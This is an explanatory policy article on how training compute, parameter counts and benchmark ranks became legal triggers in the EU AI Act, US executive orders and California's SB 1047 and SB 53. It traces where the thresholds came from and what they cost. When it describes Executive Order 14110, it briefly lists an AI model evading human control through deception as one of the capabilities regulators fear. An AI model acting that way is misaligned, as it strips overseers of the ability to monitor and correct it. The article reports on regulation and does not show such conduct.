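# How rough AI quantities such as training compute became legal triggers

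## What training compute, parameter counts and leaderboard ranks measure

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations performed to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have used it to decide which AI models to regulate. European law also uses the size of a model, and some government procurement uses models' places on public rankings. Lawmakers and officials use these quantities, though none of them measures danger, because danger is hard to measure and the quantities are comparatively easy to measure.

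Meta released the language model Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Meta's paper on it, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives its training compute as 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25. Above that threshold, according to the consolidated text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models, SB 53, which an online archive of AI legislation reproduces as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Llama 3.1 405B used less than half that amount, so the law does not cover it.

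### Where the number comes from

For an ordinary language model, anyone who knows two facts can estimate the training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that together determine how it turns an input into an output. Tokens are the pieces, usually a word or part of one, into which software cuts text before a model processes it. In Meta's sample of English, they averaged 3.94 characters. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is 3.79 × 10^25, which rounds to Meta's own figure for training compute.

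The 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which counts the operations needed to train a model on one token. In the "forward pass", which predicts the next token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter. In the "backward pass", the computer works back through the model to find how each parameter should change to improve the prediction. This takes about twice as many operations, or about four per parameter, because the computer has to trace the error to both the parameters and the intermediate results passed between the model's layers. Together, the two passes take about six operations per parameter for each token.

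The formula omits some computation, mainly the comparison of each token with the other tokens in the same passage. Kaplan and colleagues dropped that term because it is small in large models. It is also small for Llama. With Meta's published dimensions (126 layers, 16,384 numbers to represent each token, passages of 8,192 tokens), Kaplan's fuller formula gives a result about 4% higher.

Counting the wrong parameters can cause a much larger error. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and for these the formula requires the number of active parameters, not the total. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, still calls the formula the standard approximation. It lists Trinity Large as having 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and 17 trillion training tokens. The correct estimate is 1.3 × 10^24, far below the EU line. Using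 all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10^25, well above it.

The operations in all these figures are floating-point operations, or FLOP. A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, some digits and an exponent, and one FLOP is one arithmetic step with such numbers. Confusingly, chipmakers use almost the same abbreviation for a speed, operations per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to how fast it goes. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, work through an example: an Nvidia A100 chip with a speed of 312 trillion operations per second gets through 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, Llama's training would have taken 200,000 such chips a week. In practice it would have taken them longer, since training never runs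 chips at their rated speed. (Meta, on newer chips, got about 40% of it.)

### Inputs, sizes and performances

Training compute measures how much computation went into a model. Like the number of training tokens, it is an input, while the parameter count is a measure of size. Neither kind of number measures what the finished model can do, and the two kinds don't rank models in the same order.

A model with fewer parameters can take more compute to train. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) estimates the training compute of several unnamed small models. One has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, for an estimated 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion training tokens, for an estimated 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission's rough test for whether a language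 model counts as "general-purpose" is 10^23 FLOP, so of these two models, only the smaller exceeds it. The difference in compute can be even larger among very large models. Llama 3.1 405B took about 29 times the compute of Trinity Large, though they have nearly the same total number of parameters.

Developers or outside testers measure performance separately, by scoring models on fixed sets of tasks called benchmarks. One of the best known, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and Meta reported a score of 87.3% for Llama 3.1 405B. A leaderboard rank is a model's place in a public ordering, by benchmark score or by users' votes. It measures performance only relative to the other models on the list, so a model can drop several places in a month without changing at all.

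A model's rank can also change with how the test is given. In Meta's comparison of five large models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first on MMLU, OpenAI's GPT-4o second and Llama third when each question came with five worked examples. Meta also reported results for the same models and questions without the examples, with the models reasoning step by step before most of the answers. On those, GPT-4o came first, Llama second and Claude third, with 0.4 percentage points between first and third.

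### Why lawmakers settle for a proxy

Safety laws are ultimately about risk, which the EU's AI Act defines as the probability of harm combined with its severity (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 3*). Nobody can determine either from the model alone, because both depend on who uses it and for what. They also depend on factors unrelated to the model, and Heim and Koessler mention the number of malicious actors, how capable they are, and how well a society's institutions cope with attacks and failures. Before training, there is no model to examine. Testing a finished model may not be enough either, because people may understand its full range of capabilities better once it is on the market, as EU lawmakers acknowledged (AI Act Service Desk, *Recital 111*).

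Compute, which is easy to measure, therefore serves as a proxy for risk, which is hard to measure. How well it works depends on the connection between the two, which has several steps. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error (researchers call the regularities "scaling laws"), lower error tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability can mean greater potential for harm. Each of these relationships is loose, so even Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk".

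The main advantage of compute is that developers can estimate it before training starts. Meta fixed Llama's budget at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, then used the results of many small training runs to estimate that a model with 402 billion parameters would make the best use of it. Meta chose 405 billion. It had therefore set the figure that matters under both laws before it decided how big the model would be. EU lawmakers relied on this kind of planning. The European Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before the main training run begins, and to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold.

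A rule about performance can't apply that early. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls a model "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A developer has to build a model to find out whether it meets that definition. Forecasts can help a little. Meta predicted Llama's score on one benchmark of science questions by combining small training runs, of at most 10^22 FLOP, with results from its older and larger Llama 2 models, and the prediction was only slightly too low. But Meta needed its own private experiments to make the prediction, and a score on science questions is only a proxy for what legislators worry about.

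Outsiders can also check an input. A cloud company that rents out chips knows roughly how much computing a customer has used, and Heim and Koessler point out that it can confirm the amount without seeing the customer's data or model design. California wrote these preferences into SB 53, which requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how complicated the determination is, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify it. An estimate of risk would be hard to make before training, complicated to produce, and difficult for outsiders to verify.

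Training compute also tracks the cost of a training run. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 prices, the chip time costs about $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP run and about $70 million for a 10^26 FLOP run. A high threshold therefore spares universities and small companies. That may be good policy, but the reason for it is who can afford to comply, which would apply even if compute had no connection to danger.

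### What a wrong number costs

A threshold can catch a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. The Commission's guidelines give a hypothetical example of the first error, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech. It meets the criteria for a general-purpose model because it generates text and exceeds 10^23 FLOP, but it plainly isn't general-purpose, and the Commission would not treat it as such. California's legislators acknowledged the second error in SB 53, conceding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law.

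Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Raise it, and fewer harmless models are above it but more dangerous ones are below. A single number could avoid both errors only if compute sorted models exactly by how dangerous they are. Llama 3.1 405B sits where the trade is visible. If it poses no systemic risk, the EU has a false catch; if it could help somebody kill dozens of people, California has a miss. (Strictly, both laws could be right about it. California's concern is events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over a billion dollars of damage, while the EU's definition of systemic risk extends to fundamental rights and "society as a whole".)

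How much either error matters depends on how the number is used. A law or tender can use it to require a report, raise a rebuttable presumption, define who is covered, or rank bidders.

A reporting requirement is the mildest legal consequence of crossing a compute threshold. A developer that notifies the European Commission has to give its compute estimate to two significant figures and explain how it arrived at it. If the model turns out to be harmless, the developer has only done some extra paperwork. Missing a harmful model is worse, because the regulator may not learn that the model exists until it is in use.

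The same EU threshold also raises a rebuttable presumption, meaning a legal conclusion that holds unless the affected party shows otherwise. Wrongly catching a model is expensive for its developer, who must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. The developer can argue that its model, exceptionally, doesn't match the most advanced ones, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Citing safeguards doesn't help, because the Commission's position is that they don't make a model less capable. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it finds the capabilities or impact equivalent.

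California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers can't get a model above that threshold exempted by proving it harmless, and officials can't add one below it. The Department of Technology can recommend a different definition, but only the legislature can adopt it, so an error in the threshold lasts until the statute is amended. The law's fairly modest duties soften the effect of covering a harmless model. Developers mainly have to publish information about the model and report critical safety incidents, with more required of companies whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. This fits a rule of thumb from Heim and Koessler that the cruder the proxy, the cheaper to comply with and less final the attached requirements should be.

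Leaderboard ranks are too rough to use for choosing between bidders. If a government agency gave a contract to the model with the highest MMLU score, then by Meta's figures Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have won if the questions included worked examples and come third if they didn't. A difference of a point or two would hardly matter to a reporting duty, but it would decide the contract. A high rank also wouldn't be evidence that the winning model was safe.

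Heim and Koessler recommend using compute as a filter and then examining the selected models more closely, as does *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. This works well when the filter catches a harmless model, because evaluators can clear it. It does little about dangerous models below the threshold, since they never reach the evaluators. Even the Commission's power to designate such a model helps only after somebody has noticed it.

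## How 10^25 operations and a billion parameters entered the EU AI Act

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, based its 2021 draft of the AI Act on how AI is used. It wanted to ban some uses, put strict rules on those it classed as high-risk, and leave most of the rest alone. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis from the weeks after the December 2023 deal on the Act, the Commission expected high-risk uses to make up no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications. Under the draft, a company that trained a general model and sold access to it would have had almost no duties beyond cooperating with customers who built high-risk products on it. The model's size and training compute would have made no legal difference.

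General-purpose AI entered the negotiations before ChatGPT existed. An EU law needs the agreement of the Parliament and the Council. The Council represents the national governments, and its presidency passes to another country every six months. The Slovenian presidency explicitly excluded general-purpose AI in 2021, and the French presidency brought it back in 2022. In December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Council agreed on a position that extended some of the requirements for high-risk AI to providers of general-purpose systems. Providers could have avoided these requirements by ruling out high-risk uses in their terms.

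The next step was the position that Parliament adopted in June 2023, which, according to Tech Policy Press, reflected the urgency that ChatGPT had created. It covered every "foundation model", the usual term at the time for a large model that other companies adapt to many purposes. Providers would have had to test their models, reduce foreseeable risks and document any that remained. Providers of models that generate text or images would have had extra transparency duties. Neither Parliament nor the Council had yet proposed a threshold for size or compute.

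### Compute enters the talks

Parliament, Council and Commission settle their differences in closed meetings called trilogues. Before the trilogue on 24 October 2023, the Spanish presidency circulated a three-tier plan. Its opponents described the plan in *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement by the European AI Forum, Aleph Alpha and two other AI companies. All foundation models would have had transparency duties. "Very capable" models, which the presidency proposed to identify by training compute, would have had further duties. The third tier covered widely used general-purpose systems, identified by their number of registered users. The statement includes no compute figure.

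Only part of the idea's origin is on record. A prominent July 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI suggested, as one simple approach, treating any foundation model above a set amount of compute, such as 10^26 FLOP, as potentially dangerous. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* quotes that passage and concludes that the EU adopted the approach. It also credits a "Center for AI Governance" with introducing compute measurements, but its footnote cites *Compute trends across three areas of machine learning*, which, judging by its title, is about how compute has grown and so offers little support for that claim. During the trilogues, RCG, a science-policy organisation, also proposed defining frontier models by a compute threshold, with the figure left to benchmarking authorities.

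Google lobbied against the whole approach in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023). It accepted that larger models tend to be more capable, but only as long as the architecture, training algorithm and data stay the same, and developers keep changing all of them. It argued that a compute threshold would treat two models trained with equal compute alike, even if only one developer screened the data and tested for safety throughout. Google also objected to counting users, because a model with a few users in critical sectors could do more damage than one that millions use for trivial tasks. It preferred to score models on benchmarks, and compared this to crash-testing cars instead of inspecting how they are made.

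This is a good argument against treating compute as a measure of risk, but it offered little alternative in 2023. Google conceded that nobody had established suitable benchmarks and that a capable model is not necessarily a risky one. It wanted voluntary codes to supply the details, so the Act itself would have had no working test for deciding which models it covered.

The European AI Forum went further than Google and denied any correlation between FLOP and capability. That is hard to reconcile with the scaling laws, or even with Google's own paper. The Forum's statement also defines FLOPS as operations per second, which measures speed rather than total computation. It made better practical objections, namely that lawmakers would have to keep updating any fixed figure and that companies could design their models to stay below it.

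### From 10^26 to 10^25 in eight days

After the October trilogue, an agreement on tiers looked close. Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, reported that Parliament had given up its plan to regulate all foundation models in the same way, and that the Spanish presidency followed with a draft on 5 November. France, Germany and Italy then pulled back. On 18 November, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, they circulated a paper asking for a code of conduct in place of rules in the Act, with no sanctions at first. They argued that the risk lies more in how people apply AI than in the technology. A day later the Commission offered a weaker plan, which TIME saw, with only a non-binding code for the most powerful models. On 1 December, Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, still described the Council as divided between the Spanish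 presidency and those three governments.

TIME and a briefing by the law firm Gibson Dunn, *The EU Agrees on a Path Forward for the AI Act* (2023), both credit the Commission with the original two-tier idea. Neither mentions who first proposed a numerical threshold.

In its note of 28 November to the national ambassadors, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the presidency proposed to presume "high impact capabilities" in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations (misprinted as "10~26"). Separately, it proposed to presume significant market impact for any model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The note gives no reason for either figure. The presidency asked the ambassadors whether they could accept the scheme as a whole and raised specific questions about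 energy reporting and open-source models, but did not ask where to set the thresholds.

By 6 December, when the final trilogue began, 10^26 had become 10^25. The new figure is in the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a draft that marks its changes against an earlier compromise text by the Commission. Again there is no reason beside it. Other provisions moved in the same eight days:

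| | Presidency draft, 28 November 2023 | Compromise draft, 6 December 2023 | Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption of high-impact capabilities | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^25 operations | Above 10^25 operations |
| 10,000 business users | Separate presumption in the main article | Gone from the main article | One criterion in Annex XIII |
| A billion parameters | Absent from the definitions | In a proposed recital | In Recital 98 |
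| How the Commission can change the compute figure | Implementing act | Delegated act | Delegated act |
| Who must evaluate their models | All providers of general-purpose models | Only providers of models with systemic risk | Only providers of models with systemic risk |

The drafters worked fast, and one point of the December draft refers to itself because somebody deleted the criterion about users without updating the cross-reference.

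The change from implementing to delegated acts determines who controls the compute threshold. National governments supervise the Commission's implementing acts through committees, whereas either Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act. The presidency wrote in November that it preferred implementing acts because they give member states more influence, but that it would probably have to give way to Parliament on some of them. Parliament secured delegated acts for the compute threshold.

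Neither draft explains the choice of 10^25, and the Act's recitals justify using compute but not that figure. The best clue is a count of models in *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo that the policy non-profit The Future Society published as the final trilogue approached. It found no models above 10^26, two between 10^25 and 10^26, and eight, from six companies, between 10^24 and 10^25. The two were GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25, and an unconfirmed model from the company Inflection. By that count, the November draft's category would have been empty unless a model qualified through the test for business users, while the December draft's category would have included GPT-4.

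In a set of questions and answers published later, the European Commission describes 10^25 as a threshold for capturing the most advanced models. But this explanation came after the threshold was chosen, and it doesn't account for the presidency's earlier choice of 10^26. That figure matched both the July 2023 paper and the US executive order of October 2023, though the presidency cited neither.

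The last row of the table suggests another possible motive. The November text would have required every provider of a general-purpose model to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods. The December text required this only for models above the compute threshold. Negotiators who gave up evaluation for models below the threshold may have wanted a lower threshold in return. This is an inference from the two texts, and no document records such a trade.

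The range under discussion was much wider than these two figures. The Future Society described the thresholds as "hotly debated", ranging from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP, but did not say who favoured which figure. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* gives the same range, but cites The Future Society's memo for it. A model with a billion parameters would reach 10^21 FLOP after training on only about 170 billion tokens, so the lowest threshold would have covered a great many small models, while the highest would have covered none.

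On 7 December, Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a report by the news site Euractiv that negotiators had provisionally agreed on a threshold of 10^25 operations and an annex of criteria for designating other models. The full political deal followed on the night of 8 to 9 December. Gibson Dunn's lawyers interpreted the tiers as a compromise between Parliament, which had wanted duties for all foundation models, and the governments that had wanted none in the Act.

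### Too high for Hacker, too low for Clark

Within two days, the law professor Philipp Hacker objected in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023) that the 10^25 threshold was too high. Hacker knew of only GPT-4, and possibly Google's Gemini and one or two others, above it. A threshold of 10^24 would also have covered GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard, which were already on the market and, in Hacker's view, already posed systemic risks. Hacker asked the Commission to lower the figure by delegated act. The statement also recommends a ban on releasing models for anyone to download from around 10^23 FLOP, because users can remove the safety measures.

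Hacker's case that developers could afford this relied on a memo from The Future Society, which had recommended stricter duties from 10^24 operations. The memo estimates that complying with Parliament's rules, the strictest version under discussion, would cost the developer of a 10^24 model about €820,000, or 1.3% of its total investment of €61 million. But €41 million of that investment is salaries, a figure the memo derived from half of OpenAI's 2022 staff costs and applied to models of every size. For a developer with a much smaller team, the percentage would be considerably higher.

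Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, approached the threshold from the cost of computing. In March 2024 Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, worked out what it would cost to reach each line:

- An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second at low (8-bit) precision. At 40% efficiency, that comes to 2.88 × 10^18 operations per hour.
- A run of 10^25 operations therefore takes about 3.47 million chip-hours.
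- At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $6.9 million. Adding half again for bugs and failed runs gives $10.4 million.

The same method gives a cost of $69 million to $104 million for 10^26 operations. Clark thought that very few companies had spent $100 million on one training run. He thought that many had spent $10 million, and guessed that the French company Mistral was one of them. He therefore predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies and systems than it had expected when it wrote the law.

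Other estimates of the cost of a 10^25-operation training run are much higher. The Commission's questions and answers put it in the tens of millions, and The Future Society at €234 million. Much of the gap arises because Clark priced rented chip time, while The Future Society assumed that a developer buys the chips and other hardware and pays a year of salaries. The choice of method also matters for Hacker's proposal. By Clark's method, renting the chips for a 10^24 run costs about $1 million, so the memo's €820,000 of compliance costs would nearly double the bill for a company that already has its staff and data.

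Clark's prediction held up. In spring 2025, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported in *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had said large numbers of models were likely above the threshold. Regnier added that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. The first observation is a reason to raise the threshold, which would spare some of the models above it, while the second is a reason to lower it, which would catch efficient models like DeepSeek's.

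*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* had argued that any FLOP threshold would become less useful over time, because small models trained on more and better data were already beating larger ones.

### Articles 51 and 52 and Annex XIII

Under Article 51 of the final Act, a model enters the systemic-risk category if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.

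The Act uses compute only as evidence of those capabilities, by presuming that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The standard in the definition rises as developers release better models, but the threshold stays at 10^25 until somebody changes it. A model can therefore fall well behind the frontier and still be above the threshold.

Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes 10^25 operations as an "initial threshold" that the Commission should adjust as algorithms and hardware improve, and supplement with benchmarks. It describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for capability, given the state of the art when the law took effect. The Commission's thresholds should also be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. The December draft only empowered the Commission to amend the figure, but Article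 51 of the final text requires it to do so when necessary.

Article 52 sets out the procedure. A developer planning a run of 2 × 10^25 operations, for example, would go through it like this:

1. It sends the Commission its notification within the two-week deadline.
2. With the notification, it can argue against the presumption, for example by showing that the model's capabilities fall short of the most advanced ones.
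3. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument. If it accepts, the extra duties end from that moment. If it rejects, the model stays in the category.
4. The Commission publishes a list of the models in the category, without revealing trade secrets.

In its published answers to common questions, the European Commission adds that it may consider evidence that arrives after the notification, and may attach conditions for reassessing the model. This helps developers that notify before training has finished, because they can't yet show how capable the model is.

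The closest precedent is the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, companies can rebut their designation as "gatekeepers" under that law in a similar way. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform has to go to court to challenge its designation. The paper suggests that lawmakers allowed a rebuttal for AI because they knew so little about the systemic risks of highly capable models.

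Below the line, the Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It then judges the model by the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images;
- benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
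- its reach in the market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end users.

The criteria dropped from the main article remain in this list. Having 10,000 business users, which would have triggered its own presumption under the November 2023 text, became one consideration among several. The list also includes the number of parameters but gives no figure, so the Commission has to decide how many count as a lot. Unlike with the compute threshold, developers can't calculate in advance whether their models will be designated. But the Commission can designate a model like DeepSeek's without changing the threshold for everyone else.

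### A billion parameters, and the figure that replaced it

The billion-parameter figure concerns whether a model is general-purpose at all. The Act's definition requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, but it contains no number. Negotiators put one in the preamble. The draft of 6 December proposed a recital under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, can display that generality. The recital was ungrammatical and gave no reason for choosing a billion.

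The final version, Recital 98, is firmer: such models "should be considered" to display significant generality. A recital guides the interpretation of a law but doesn't create duties, so this never became a formal threshold. The draft had also envisaged that the Commission could update the technical elements of the definition as technology changed, but that sentence is not in Recital 98.

This left developers with a vague definition and a rough hint about size. In April 2025 the AI Office (2025), the part of the Commission that supervises these models, opened a consultation on guidelines to clarify who had to comply from 2 August, and the Commission issued the guidelines in July. Under these, a model counts as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The output condition excludes, for instance, a large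 model that only plays chess.

The European Commission says that 10^23 operations corresponds to the compute typically used to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. This holds only if the dataset is enormous. Under the formula of six operations per parameter per token, a billion-parameter model needs almost 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^23, more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. With one trillion tokens, still a large dataset, it would reach only 6 × 10^21.

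The new test can therefore classify a model differently from the old one. Of the two small models in the guidelines' annex, the one with 3.8 billion parameters meets the recital's test but falls below the compute threshold, while the one with 600 million does the reverse. Compute has the advantage of reflecting the amount of data as well as the model's size, whereas the recital specifies only "a large amount" of data. The change also relaxes the test for many small models trained on moderate amounts of text.

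Neither a billion parameters nor 10^23 operations is enough by itself to determine whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission calls its 10^23 figure indicative, and accepts that a model above it may lack generality and that one below it may have enough. It uses a third of the original model's compute as a similar guide to when a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself. The 10^23 figure has less legal weight than the presumption at 10^25, because it is in guidelines that the Commission can revise on its own and that do not bind the courts. The 10^25 presumption is in the Act, and changing it takes a delegated act that Parliament or the Council can block.

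In 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act. The changes listed in its summary include later dates for the high-risk rules, simpler paperwork for mid-sized companies and a larger supervisory role for the AI Office. None of the listed changes concerns 10^25, 10^23, Annex XIII or the billion parameters. The consolidated text of Article 51 still has the 10^25 threshold that negotiators agreed on in December 2023, though there was a dispute in 2026 over raising it.

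## How US executive orders and state laws adopted 10^26, and where they moved next

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, four weeks before the Spanish presidency in Brussels proposed its threshold of 10^26 operations. An executive order directs federal agencies without a vote in Congress, and a later president can cancel it. This one required the Department of Commerce to make companies report on their most powerful models, so it had to specify which models were covered.

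*Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, does this in two ways. It first defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, is useful in many contexts and has "at least tens of billions of parameters". The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with safeguards still counts, as it does under the European Commission's later guidelines.

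Developers would have struggled to apply this definition. "Tens of billions" is not an exact number, and nobody knows whether a model could help make a weapon until somebody has tested it. The order therefore added interim figures, which applied until the Department of Commerce set its own technical conditions:

- Companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
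- For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23.
- Companies also had to report any computing cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second and network links faster than 100 gigabits per second.

Any language model above the 10^26 threshold would almost certainly have had tens of billions of parameters anyway, so the parameter count was almost irrelevant. By the usual formula, a model with 10 billion parameters would need about 1,700 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, more than 100 times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

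The cluster figure is a speed, unlike the other two. Jack Clark puts an Nvidia H100 chip at 2 × 10^15 operations per second, so the figure corresponds to about 50,000 chips. A cluster that fast would reach 10^26 operations in 12 days at full speed, or in about a month at 40% efficiency. Through the requirement, the government therefore learned where companies could train a reportable model within weeks, even if they hadn't announced one.

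The order also directed the Department of Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious hacking. Under the interim test, the training run had to both exceed 10^26 operations and take place on a cluster above the speed threshold. A foreign customer could have avoided the rule by training for longer on a slower cluster.

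### Where the figures came from

The order gives no reason for any of its figures. The closest known precedent for 10^26 is the July 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation, which used the figure as an example of a simple threshold. The match suggests, but doesn't prove, that the paper influenced the White House.

The 10^26 threshold suits a reporting duty aimed at future models. By The Future Society's count, no model had yet exceeded it. With a threshold just above the largest existing models, the government would learn about the next generation without requiring reports on products already in use.

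The threshold for models trained on biological data is harder to explain. It is a thousand times lower than the general threshold, which implies that the White House considered these models dangerous at a much smaller scale. But in the same order, the White House commissioned a National Academies study on how AI, including models trained on biological data, could increase biosecurity risks, and asked the Department of Homeland Security which types of model might present such risks. It had set a number before it received the research that could have supported one. Setting the number early may have been a sensible precaution, since waiting would have left these models subject only to the general threshold.

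The word "primarily" also creates an odd boundary. If it means more than half, a developer would have had to report a model trained on 51% protein sequences at 10^23 operations, but one trained on 49% protein sequences and the rest ordinary text only at 10^26.

The order required the Department of Commerce to define the technical conditions and update them regularly. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent reporting rule that kept the 10^26 threshold for models, but never finalised it.

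### From reports to export licences

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Department of Commerce had already used 10^26 in a separate regulation, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which it published in mid-January.

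Most of that rule concerned exports of AI chips, but it also introduced controls on model weights, the learned parameters that anyone with enough hardware can use to run a model. Companies would have needed a licence to send most countries the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted models whose weights were already public, because requiring a licence would not stop people from downloading them.

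Biden's order required companies above the threshold to report information to the government, but the export rule would have required them to get permission before sending their own models abroad. The rule also used 10^26 as evidence that a model was worth protecting from foreign rivals, which is a different question from whether it could cause harm at home.

The Department of Commerce announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with the many countries it placed in a lower tier. The department objected to the licensing system as a whole and did not address whether 10^26 was a good way to choose models. After that, the figure remained mainly in state law.

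### California adds a price

State legislators began work on compute thresholds while Biden's order was still in force. California's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, was the first state or national bill to focus specifically on extreme risks from frontier models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. One of the main disputes was how to decide which models the bill should cover.

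The final version covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. In 2024 the two thresholds were close. Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10^26 operations would cost $70 million, and at that rate $100 million would have paid for about 1.4 × 10^26.

The compute and cost tests would have drifted apart as computing became cheaper. If the price of an operation halved, a developer could perform about 2.9 × 10^26 operations before spending $100 million. The cost test would therefore have raised the effective compute threshold without a vote, and kept small companies outside the law as large training runs became affordable. It would also have exempted models because chips were cheaper, which doesn't make a model any safer. Algorithmic efficiency adds to this problem, since each year developers can get more capability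 from the same number of operations.

The bill imposed heavy duties within this scope. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists annual audits by independent assessors, a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, and penalties of up to 10% of a model's compute cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that had just crossed the $100 million mark, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. The bill would also have created new legal liability for developers.

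Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, summarises his objection as concern that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. In his veto message, Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

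The point about small models is correct, but it is a weak reason for a veto. If small models can also be dangerous, legislators have a reason to cover more models, and the large ones are no safer. The veto message also proposed no other measure. The complaint about settings and decisions is a more basic disagreement. It resembles the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, which regulated uses and ignored size. Regulating by use is poorly suited to the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent, because someone who uses a model to help build a weapon won't register that as a high-risk use.

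### The same number, with lighter duties

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a new approach, and they published their final report in June 2025. The legislature tried to carry out their recommendations in SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. SB 53 kept the earlier bill's 10^26 threshold, even though Newsom had vetoed that bill for concentrating on large models.

The duties changed much more than the scope between SB 1047 and SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours, caps penalties at $1 million per violation and requires less information about testing. It does not require an annual audit. The compute threshold measures danger no better than it did in SB 1047, but a mistake burdens a developer much less.

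SB 53 also replaced the cost test with a revenue test. According to another Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis, a "large frontier developer" is one with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, and the aim was to spare smaller companies and less capable systems. The law also counts revenue from a developer's affiliates, so a large company can't avoid the test by training its models in a small subsidiary.

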